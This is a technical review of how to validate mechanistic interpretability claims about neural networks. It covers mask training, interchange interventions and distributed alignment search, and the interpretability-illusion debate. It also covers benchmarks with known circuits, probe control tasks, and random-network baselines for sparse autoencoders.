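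Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested both keeping and deleting the weights that a mask selects. In one of their tasks, a network sees four pictures of two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick out the fourth. They trained a mask for "inside" and checked whether the kept weights handled "inside" better than "touching". They then deleted those weights and checked whether the network did worse on "inside" than on "touching". Across several image networks and a small language model, many networks passed to some degree, but most did not separate the two skills cleanly. These results suggest more specialisation than the arithmetic experiments did, but they do not test reuse.

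These comparisons need a realistic baseline. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the connections a language model uses to answer a single question, deleted those connections and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained. On two multiple-choice exams the score was about 0.1 to 0.2, but randomly chosen sets of connections scored the same, so a lower score could not be expected. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that ranking a model's parts at random earns about 0.25 on one common score, because the score averages over subnetworks of increasing size and the largest include everything.

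### Masks on language models

Masking single weights in a large language model would involve billions of choices, so researchers often mask larger units. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learns masks for whole blocks of GPT-2 and for the neurons inside them. Switching off a block also switches off its neurons. This suits a designer who wants to know whether a job needs a module and, if so, which parts.

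Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, down to about one nonzero weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then trained a mask over the model's nodes, such as individual neurons. The mask used a hard step in the forward pass and a smooth slope in the backward pass, much like the straight-through estimator. They fixed each deleted node at its average value instead of setting it to zero. This avoids some of the damage that unfamiliar values cause.

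They looked for the smallest subnetwork, or circuit, that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting a circuit from the full model made the model much worse at the task.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether the mark is single or double. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, carries the type to the end of the string.

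Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a longer list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's score that the full model uses the circuit, because if the mask had merely created a working circuit, there would be no reason to expect this error in the full model.

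Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, choosing ones that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Mask training was therefore tested in a favourable case, and the results don't show what it would find in a leading commercial model.

A circuit that passes such tests may not be the only one that does the job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks of the same language model that both work out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Both had perfect accuracy, but only 4.1 per cent of each one's connections were also in the other. A designer who finds a job's weights in the intended module should therefore search again with that module switched off. If a second mask succeeds elsewhere, and a random network can't match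 it, the network can also do the job outside the intended module.

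## Training a map between the network and the intended algorithm

A mask can show which weights a task needs, but not whether the network follows the intermediate steps the designer intended. Suppose a network is designed to add three numbers, a, b and c, by computing s = a + b in one module and adding c in a later one. A network that adds b and c first gives the same answers. To tell the two apart, a tester can swap an internal value between runs on two inputs and check whether the answers change as they would under the design.

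### Swapping internal values

This test is based on causal abstraction. The tester writes the intended algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. Here the rules are s = a + b and y = s + c, where y is the answer. The tester then matches each variable to a part of the network, for example s to the output of the first module. In an interchange intervention, the tester runs the network on one input, the base, but sets the matched part to the value it had on another input, the source.

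Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, the source gives s = 4 + 5 = 9. Replacing the base's s with this value should change the base's answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the corresponding swap, it agrees with the algorithm on this swap.

This pair is a weak test because rival algorithms give the same result. If the module held b + c, the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12, and if it held a + c, the swap would give 10 + 2 = 12. With the source (4, 6, 8), the predictions for a + b, b + c and a + c are 13, 15 and 14, so a tester should choose pairs like this one, for which the results differ.

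Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network's answer equals the algorithm's. Even a score of 100 per cent covers only internal values that real inputs produce. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this condition as a restricted form of full causal abstraction, which also lets the tester set the matched part to other values.

### Learning a rotation

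Matching an algorithm's variables to individual neurons can fail even when the network follows the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, a network that receives two bits, p and q, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs.

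Suppose we match h₁ to p and swap their values from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm now has two ones, so it outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false". This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 94 per cent. For comparison, a network that always output "false" would score 75 per cent, because the algorithm outputs "true" after only four of the 16 swaps.

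The hidden units contain p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If the tester rotates them back, makes the swap and rotates them forward again, all 16 swaps succeed. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find such a rotation. Let h_b and h_s be a layer's activity on the base and the source, R the rotation, and k the number of dimensions assigned to the variable. The altered activity is

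h\* = R⁻¹(the first k numbers of R·h_s, followed by the remaining numbers of R·h_b)

The loss is the average of −ln P(y\*), where y\* is the algorithm's answer after the swap and P(y\*) is the probability the network assigns to that answer when h\* replaces h_b. Gradient descent changes only R, not the network's weights.

The tester starts with a network that already solves the task, draws many pairs of inputs and uses the algorithm to compute the right answer for each swap. The tester then trains R, measures the IIA, and repeats both steps for other layers and values of k. For comparison, the tester also searches over groups of unrotated neurons.

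Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. For example, A, A, B, B is "true" and A, B, C, C is "false". The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

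| Variables in the proposed algorithm | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| Only the comparison of the first pair | 90 | 56 | 50 |
| The identity of the first object | 52 | 53 | 51 |

The search over unrotated neurons reached only 60 per cent for both comparisons. These results are good evidence that the first layer holds the two comparisons in a rotated form. The scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three runs and was measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation.

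As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. Because the IIA rose in the wider networks, the results seem to support that conclusion only for networks as small as the one they had tested.

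### A perfect score without the computation

A module can also score 100 per cent without computing the variable. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". The proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second, and DAS aligned this variable with dimensions in layer 9 at an IIA of 100 per cent. They then trained a second rotation within those dimensions to swap only the identity of one word, and it scored 98 per cent. The dimensions therefore stored the identities of the two words, which later layers could still compare, rather than the relation between them. In the network that compares objects, the same check scored 51 per cent, so that network had stored the result of the comparison.

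The addition network shows why this happens. Suppose its first module passes on a, b and c unchanged, and the later module adds all three. DAS can choose the direction that gives a and b equal weight. Swapping along it from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) adds 3 to each of the first two numbers, giving (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12. This works for every pair, so the IIA is 100 per cent, and the same swap would also succeed on the raw inputs. The second check reveals that the first module doesn't add, because a tester can also swap a alone. If the module had replaced a and b with their sum, its output would no longer contain the information needed to do that.

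### Larger models

In DAS, the tester has to try different values of k by hand. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation, which made it practical to study Alpaca, a language model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses both methods, gives the formula. Rotated dimension i takes a share of its value from the source equal to

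σ((i − c₁)/β) · σ((c₂ − i)/β)

where σ is the function that turned l into a probability in mask training, c₁ and c₂ are the learned boundaries, and β sets how sharp they are. With boundaries at 0 and 10 and β = 1, dimension 5 takes 99 per cent of its value from the source and dimension 12 takes 12 per cent. With β = 0.1, dimension 12 takes almost nothing.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) uses Boundless DAS to look for the carry in column addition. Its pairs of sums isolate the carry well. The study uses four-digit sums, but a two-digit example shows the idea. 42 + 13 = 55 and 47 + 18 = 65 both end in 5, but only the second carries a 1. Swapping that carry into the first sum should change only the tens digit of the answer, turning 55 into 65.

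The researchers tried four layers and two positions in the text. They used 1,024 pairs to train the maps, another 256 to choose among them and 64 for the final evaluation. In both versions of the model, the best site was layer 7, just before the model worked on the column that receives the carry. The learned region took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions there, which is a lot for a variable that is either 0 or 1.

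### Steering through an unused route

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that intervening on a learned subspace can control the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x using three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, so only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

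A swap along a direction v of length 1 adds (v·h_s − v·h_b)v to the base's activity. If v points equally along the first two units, swapping from the source x = 5 into the base x = 1 changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would give the same output, so this direction has an IIA of 100 per cent. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap uses that difference to change the second unit, which can affect the output. On real inputs, the second unit is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies the wider problem of interventions that create unnatural internal states.

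Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. The variable was which of the two names came first. They trained one direction in layer 8's feed-forward network, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the hidden state after that layer, to which all components add their outputs. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100 per cent the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name, which is the intended result of the swap.

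| What they swapped | Feed-forward network (%) | Hidden state (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| All of the activity | −8 | 123.6 |

The feed-forward network has 3,072 internal units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its internal activity have no effect on anything later. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its part in those dimensions. The tests used names, places and sentence patterns that did not occur in training, but they still did not expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues could even replace the feed-forward network's weights with random ones and find a direction with a stronger effect.

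Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and call such directions facts about the geometry of the network. They applied the test of removing the disconnected part to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone accepts as genuine. Only 20 per cent of the effect remained, with an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test can reject a genuine direction.

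Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues got that figure without restoring the length to 1. They say in a footnote to their reply that restoring it would make the result worse, but it brings the output back to 5. The test still cannot separate the misleading direction from the genuine one in this network. With the length restored, both give 5. Without that correction, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the genuine one does. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the three units exchanges the directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

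Wu and colleagues also note that swapping the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, compared with 74.8 per cent for the hidden state. They treat 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, and report about 85 per cent in their own work on Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how much the model's preference shifts, because several components may share a signal without any one of them being able to change the answer alone.

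The two groups agree on the practical point that this feed-forward network carries little of the variable. A tester who looked only at the 46.7 per cent might have concluded otherwise. The simplest safeguard is to also swap the module's entire output, using inputs that differ only in the variable. That swap should work too if the module carries the variable, but here it slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name.

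### Maps that can match anything

Rotations can miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form, so one might allow the map to be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test then becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network, with perfect agreement on every swap between values that real inputs produce, under five assumptions:

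- The possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Much depends on the second assumption, because a map that can distinguish every input can act as a lookup table. Suppose a module only copies two bits, p and q, and a later module reports whether they match. The map replaces (p, q) with (m, q), where m is 1 if the bits match and 0 if they don't. It is reversible, because m and q determine p. Suppose the base is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the base's m with the source's changes it from 1 to 0 while q stays 1, so reversing the map gives p = 0. The later module receives (0, 1) and reports a mismatch, just as it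 would if the first module had compared the bits, even though the map made that comparison.

The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found such maps by gradient descent. On the task with two pairs of objects, using a reversible neural network as the map gave nearly perfect scores in all three layers, without the drop after layer 1 that Geiger and colleagues had found. The IIA still exceeded 80 per cent when the network under test had random weights.

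They then tried the Pythia language models, with between 31 and 410 million weights, on the task with two names. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. The map matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with a score of 100 per cent. It also matched the algorithm, less closely, to trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, which cannot do the task. All these models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof does not cover.

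On the task with pairs, the score for the first object's identity stayed near 50 per cent, probably because the map was too small to extract it.

### Limiting the map and testing its predictions

One reply is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the rotation's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. This makes the rotation look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring it. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may partly learn the task too.

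In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, although researchers had found variables stored non-linearly in small recurrent networks. A low score with a rotation, which is a linear map, is therefore weaker evidence against a design than a high score is for it.

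*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a principle for choosing among non-linear families of classifiers that read information from a network. The family should stay the same when someone shifts, stretches or rotates the network's internal coordinates. This rules out arbitrary choices, but the family of all possible functions also meets the condition, so a limit on complexity is still needed.

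Testing on new inputs detects maps that have memorised their training pairs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, the IIA was low. But this test would not detect a module that passes on a, b and c unchanged, because the swap works for all numbers. It also did not detect the unused route in GPT-2.

A harder test is to predict the effect of an intervention not used to train the map. Suppose the addition network must also report whether a + b is greater than 10. A tester can train the map using only the total, then swap s from (4, 7, 8) into (1, 2, 3). The total should become 14, and the answer about a + b should change from "no" to "yes". If the map had found an unused route to the total, there would be no reason to expect the second change. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction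 are the best setting for deciding which maps to allow.

A middling score may mean that the algorithm fits only some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each of the three conditions was true half the time. In layer 7, DAS seemed to find the final answer with an IIA of about 78 per cent. To see where the swaps failed, the researchers linked two inputs whenever swaps in both directions succeeded, then looked for a large group of inputs with at least 98 per cent of the possible links. For nearly all inputs in that group, "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C.

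This suggests that the layer held C and not the answer. If a swap transfers only C, it fails when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". That happens in ½ × ⅜, or 19 per cent, of pairs, which would give an IIA of 81 per cent, close to the observed 78 per cent. A tester who took 78 per cent to mean that the layer mostly works as designed would have identified the wrong variable.

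### Comparing the intermediate steps directly

IIA depends only on the network's final answer after a swap. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms that also compare the intermediate values. The axioms require one function that reads the algorithm's variables from the network's activity and another that converts such variables back into activity. The network and the algorithm are divided into matching steps, and each axiom must hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

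| Axiom | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After each step, the value read from the network equals the algorithm's value |
| Component equivalence | The same, but the algorithm starts each step from the value just read from the network |
| Prefix replaceability | The algorithm does all the steps so far, the network finishes, and the answer stays the same |
| Component replaceability | The algorithm does a single step inside the network, and the answer stays the same |

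Checking each step alone is not enough, because errors can build up. If ten steps each fail on a different 1 per cent of inputs, the whole chain may fail on 10 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs and calculating a confidence interval. If none of 1,000 inputs fails, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval is 0.37 per cent.

They applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. The transformer was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas. In their interpretation, the first layer identifies the clauses and the second tries combinations of true and false values for the variables. They report evidence that this interpretation satisfies the axioms.

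These four axioms do not resolve the dilemma, because they put no limit on the reading function. If the module passes on a, b and c, as before, the reading function can add a and b itself and report a + b and c, and the writing function can turn s and c into the activity (s, 0, c). The later module adds these numbers and gets the right total, so the earlier module satisfies all four axioms without adding anything. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A tester should also require the reading function to be simple, and check that such a function could not recover a and b separately.

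### Fixed and searched locations

A high score is stronger evidence if the designer named the location before the test. If the first module is designed to output s, the tester can examine only that output and allow only a rotation, or no trained map. Suppose the IIA is high on new inputs, a copy with random weights scores near chance, and swapping the module's whole output while holding c constant also works. These results are strong evidence that the module's output carries s in a simple form and that later components use it as the intended algorithm does. If a and b also cannot be swapped separately, it is reasonable to conclude that the module has done the addition.

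When the tester searches many layers, positions and subspace sizes, the same score supports only the weaker claim that some part of the network can play the role of s. Chance explains little of this weakening if there are many pairs. If eight useless sites each had a 50 per cent chance of success on each of 256 pairs, the best would score about 54 per cent on average, and retesting it on new pairs would remove that advantage.

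The larger problem is that the search may succeed in several places. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a given network and algorithm is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026) explains that a match between a network and an algorithm carries over to any reversible recoding of the network's variables. Agreement on interventions therefore can't by itself establish where a variable is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of search "what-then-where", because it assumes the algorithm and then looks for where the network implements it. A high score at the best site does not rule out a different algorithm that fits equally well.

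A tester who finds s in an unexpected layer can predict that s will appear in the same layer of a new copy of the network, then train that copy from a different random start and test only that layer. If the search finds s outside the module meant to compute it, the network may still follow the intended algorithm, but the claim that the module computes s needs a separate test.

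## Testing the test on networks whose answer is known

Some of the methods described so far have passed networks that lacked the structure in question. Masks gave random networks new abilities, and flexible maps matched algorithms to untrained language models. To measure how often a method errs, a tester can run it on networks whose structure is known. The tester counts false alarms on networks that work as designed and missed faults on networks that don't, such as ones with random weights.

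### What a failed test means

Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of broken components and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound ones. The tester applies it to 1,000 components, of which 10 per cent are broken.

| | Broken | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |

The test flags 27 per cent of the components, but only a third of those are broken, because sound components far outnumber broken ones and the test flags some of the sound ones by mistake. A pass is more reliable, since only 10 of the 730 unflagged components (1.4 per cent) are broken. If half of the components were broken, 82 per cent of the flagged ones would be broken.

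A second test with the same error rates helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Both tests would then flag the same 81 broken components and 36 sound ones, so 69 per cent of the components flagged twice would be broken. Two ablation tests would probably make related mistakes, because redundancy causes the same errors in both.

### Programs compiled into networks

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change each item of a sequence separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Others average values from selected positions, as an attention head does.

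One program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it first marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler draws a graph of these operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then uses a library of handmade parts to translate each operation into a feed-forward or attention block, and assigns the blocks to layers. Finally, it gives every variable its own dimensions in the hidden state and writes out the weights. In the finished network, the first feed-forward layer computes the marks and the second attention layer computes the averages. A good test should confirm this and reject a false claim about the same network, such as that the first attention layer computes the averages.

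In compiled networks, most weights are zero and variables never share dimensions. To make these networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to train a single matrix that compresses the hidden state into fewer dimensions, while keeping all other weights frozen. The loss penalised differences from the original network in the output and at every layer.

The compressed version of a sorting program was almost always right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled network stores each item's target position as a list with a single 1, such as (0, 0, 1) for third place, while the compressed one seems to store a single number. Gradient descent had changed how the network represented an intermediate result, even though it could adjust only one matrix and the loss included every layer. The researchers could no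 longer treat the program as an exact description of the compressed network. They recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar" for a method.

### Networks trained to contain a circuit

For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained transformers to follow known algorithms. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit that GPT-2 uses to choose between two names. The first part of the training loss rewards right answers on ordinary inputs. The second rewards the answer that the algorithm would give after an interchange intervention on a matched component. The third penalises changes in the answer caused by swapping a component that has no role in the algorithm.

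A small example shows why the third part matters. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2. One component computes this, two others output x and −x, and the network adds all three. For x = 1, the network correctly outputs 5. Swapping in the first component's value from x = 5 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, which is also correct. But swapping in only the second component's value gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, although that component should have no influence.

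Gupta and colleagues found such stray influences in networks trained without the third part, even though those networks scored 100 per cent on the matched swaps. These networks are useful negative cases because they are harder to catch than random ones, and a tester who checked only the matched components would pass them all.

The table compares each type of network with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. The second column gives the KL divergence between the two networks' weight distributions on one task, which is 0 if the distributions are identical. For the third column, the researchers ran a circuit-finding method at many thresholds, replaced the parts it rejected with average values, and correlated the resulting accuracies with those of the normally trained networks.

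| Network | Difference in weights | Correlation of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with all three parts | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained without the third part | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The trained networks are clearly more realistic than the compiled ones by these measures, but their functions are still unusually concentrated. In GPT-2 Small, swapping a component of the published names circuit changed the answer 2.8 per cent of the time on average. In InterpBench's version, swapping the median component changed it 99 per cent of the time. Each step in that version has its own layer, which may explain part of the gap. A method that works on InterpBench may fail on a network where each component has little effect.

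Whether a test gives the known answer also depends on how the tester intervenes. In one network, swapping any component outside the circuit had almost no effect, as intended, but setting one of those components to zero noticeably changed the output on a median of 75 per cent of inputs. In the classification networks, replacing everything outside the circuit with average values at once left accuracy between 63 and 100 per cent. A tester who used zeros or averages could wrongly conclude that the known circuit was incomplete.

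### How circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC works backwards from the output, cutting connections whose removal makes little difference. Two others use gradient descent to train masks, one over components and one over connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection, and the fifth method refines this estimate by averaging gradients over several points. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random connection from the true circuit above a random one outside it.

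A randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn score from the component mask about 74 per cent of the time, and higher than one from plain attribution patching 91 per cent of the time. It is higher than one from the connection mask 54 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant lead. The researchers could not distinguish ACDC from the refined version of attribution patching. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and mask training.

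This result does not show that masks are worse on ordinary networks. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap worked, and small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them. The component mask was also scored on connections, so the researchers counted every connection between two kept components as part of its result.

Sixteen networks are also too few to measure a low error rate. If a test correctly passed all 16, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its false-alarm rate would still reach 21 per cent. If it correctly passed all 86, the interval would reach 4 per cent.

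Whether a circuit passes also depends on how researchers test it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, which lets those components use connections that the selection method never identified. Many published circuits fail stricter tests.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that gradient descent trains on the activity of a frozen network. To find out whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, a tester records the layer's activity for many labelled words, trains the probe to predict the labels, and checks the predictions on new text.

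Like the classifiers that measured leakage, a probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, one for whether a picture shows a dog and one for whether the animal is brown, and the next layer multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0. A probe could read the colour perfectly, even though colour cannot affect the answer. The information about broken Sudoku rules in HRM's states may also go unused.

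A probe can also learn the task by itself. To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task with random answers. Each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be a "verb" and "run" an "adjective". A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as larger ones and more selective.

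*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. It treats low selectivity as inconclusive, because the tester then cannot tell what the probe relied on.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions whether the control is fair, pointing out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy in the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess for unfamiliar words, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the labels mean anything.

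*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 94.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 74.5 per cent on random ones. Selectivity ranked it the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. A network's activity usually reveals which word it is processing, and a probe that can recognise the word needs to learn only one tag for it.

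### Comparing with random networks

A tester can change the network instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis showed brain regions responding to human emotions because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance.

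The paper proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on many copies with random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

Even 20 copies can give a significant result, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. If three of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or 0.040.

The researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activity. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the words, and random layers pass it on. Comparing BERT with random copies therefore measures what training added, which a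 comparison with guessing can't separate from what was already in the words.

The choice of what to randomise determines what the control can show. In another experiment, the researchers kept a language model's trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. A probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in places' locations from the word representations alone, and 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. If the researchers had also randomised the word representations, they could not have separated the layers' contribution from the words'.

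### Random directions

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of many features, need similar controls. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of those models. A language model described each feature, and the score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Scores for trained and random models were often about the same, especially for the larger models. A control that fed the network fresh random noise for every word scored near chance, so the score could detect a complete lack of structure.

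However, features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range. A feature that is active whenever the word "the" appears is easy to describe but poor evidence that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are as well as how easy they are to describe.

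In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Some versions had fixed random directions for their features, and others could not move far from random starting directions. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

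One of these baselines was only partly random, because it let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. Versions with completely fixed directions are a cleaner control.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, though they explained 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth type recovered 43 per cent. Good reconstruction was therefore not reliable evidence that an autoencoder had found the true directions.

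Repeating the search on real data raises the same concern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts shared only 30 per cent of their features.

When a tester removes a direction to see whether the network uses it, the control should change the network's state by the same amount. If the state is (10, 1), deleting the first number moves it by 10 and deleting the second moves it by 1. The first deletion might do more damage just because it is larger. A fair control for the first deletion moves the state by 10 in random directions.

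### A network with planted roles

A designer can use random networks to check whether a test detects a complete lack of learned structure, but also needs to know which roles the test can miss. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (August 2026), Tomaszewski built a system of 24 components with known roles and hid the roles from the learning program that had to discover them.

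| Role | Components | Effect of removing one | What reveals the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Large | Removing it |
| Redundant | 3 pairs | Small | Removing both does much more damage |
| Complementary | 3 pairs | Clear | Removing both does little more damage than removing one |
| Replaceable | 2, each with a standby | Clear for the active one, none for the standby | Putting the standby in its place restores the function |
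| Peripheral | 3 | Small | Small effects in every test |
| Neutral | 2 | None | No effect in any test |

Removing components one at a time makes 13 of the 24 look unimportant: six redundant, two standby, three peripheral and two neutral. Yet the eight redundant and standby components can do substantial work. Single ablations show that the complementary components matter, but not that they work in pairs.

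To detect pairs, Tomaszewski compared the damage from removing both components with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If removing either component alone does 0.01 damage and removing both does 0.30, the difference is +0.28, which indicates redundancy. If all three removals do 0.30 damage, the difference is −0.30, which indicates that the components are complementary.

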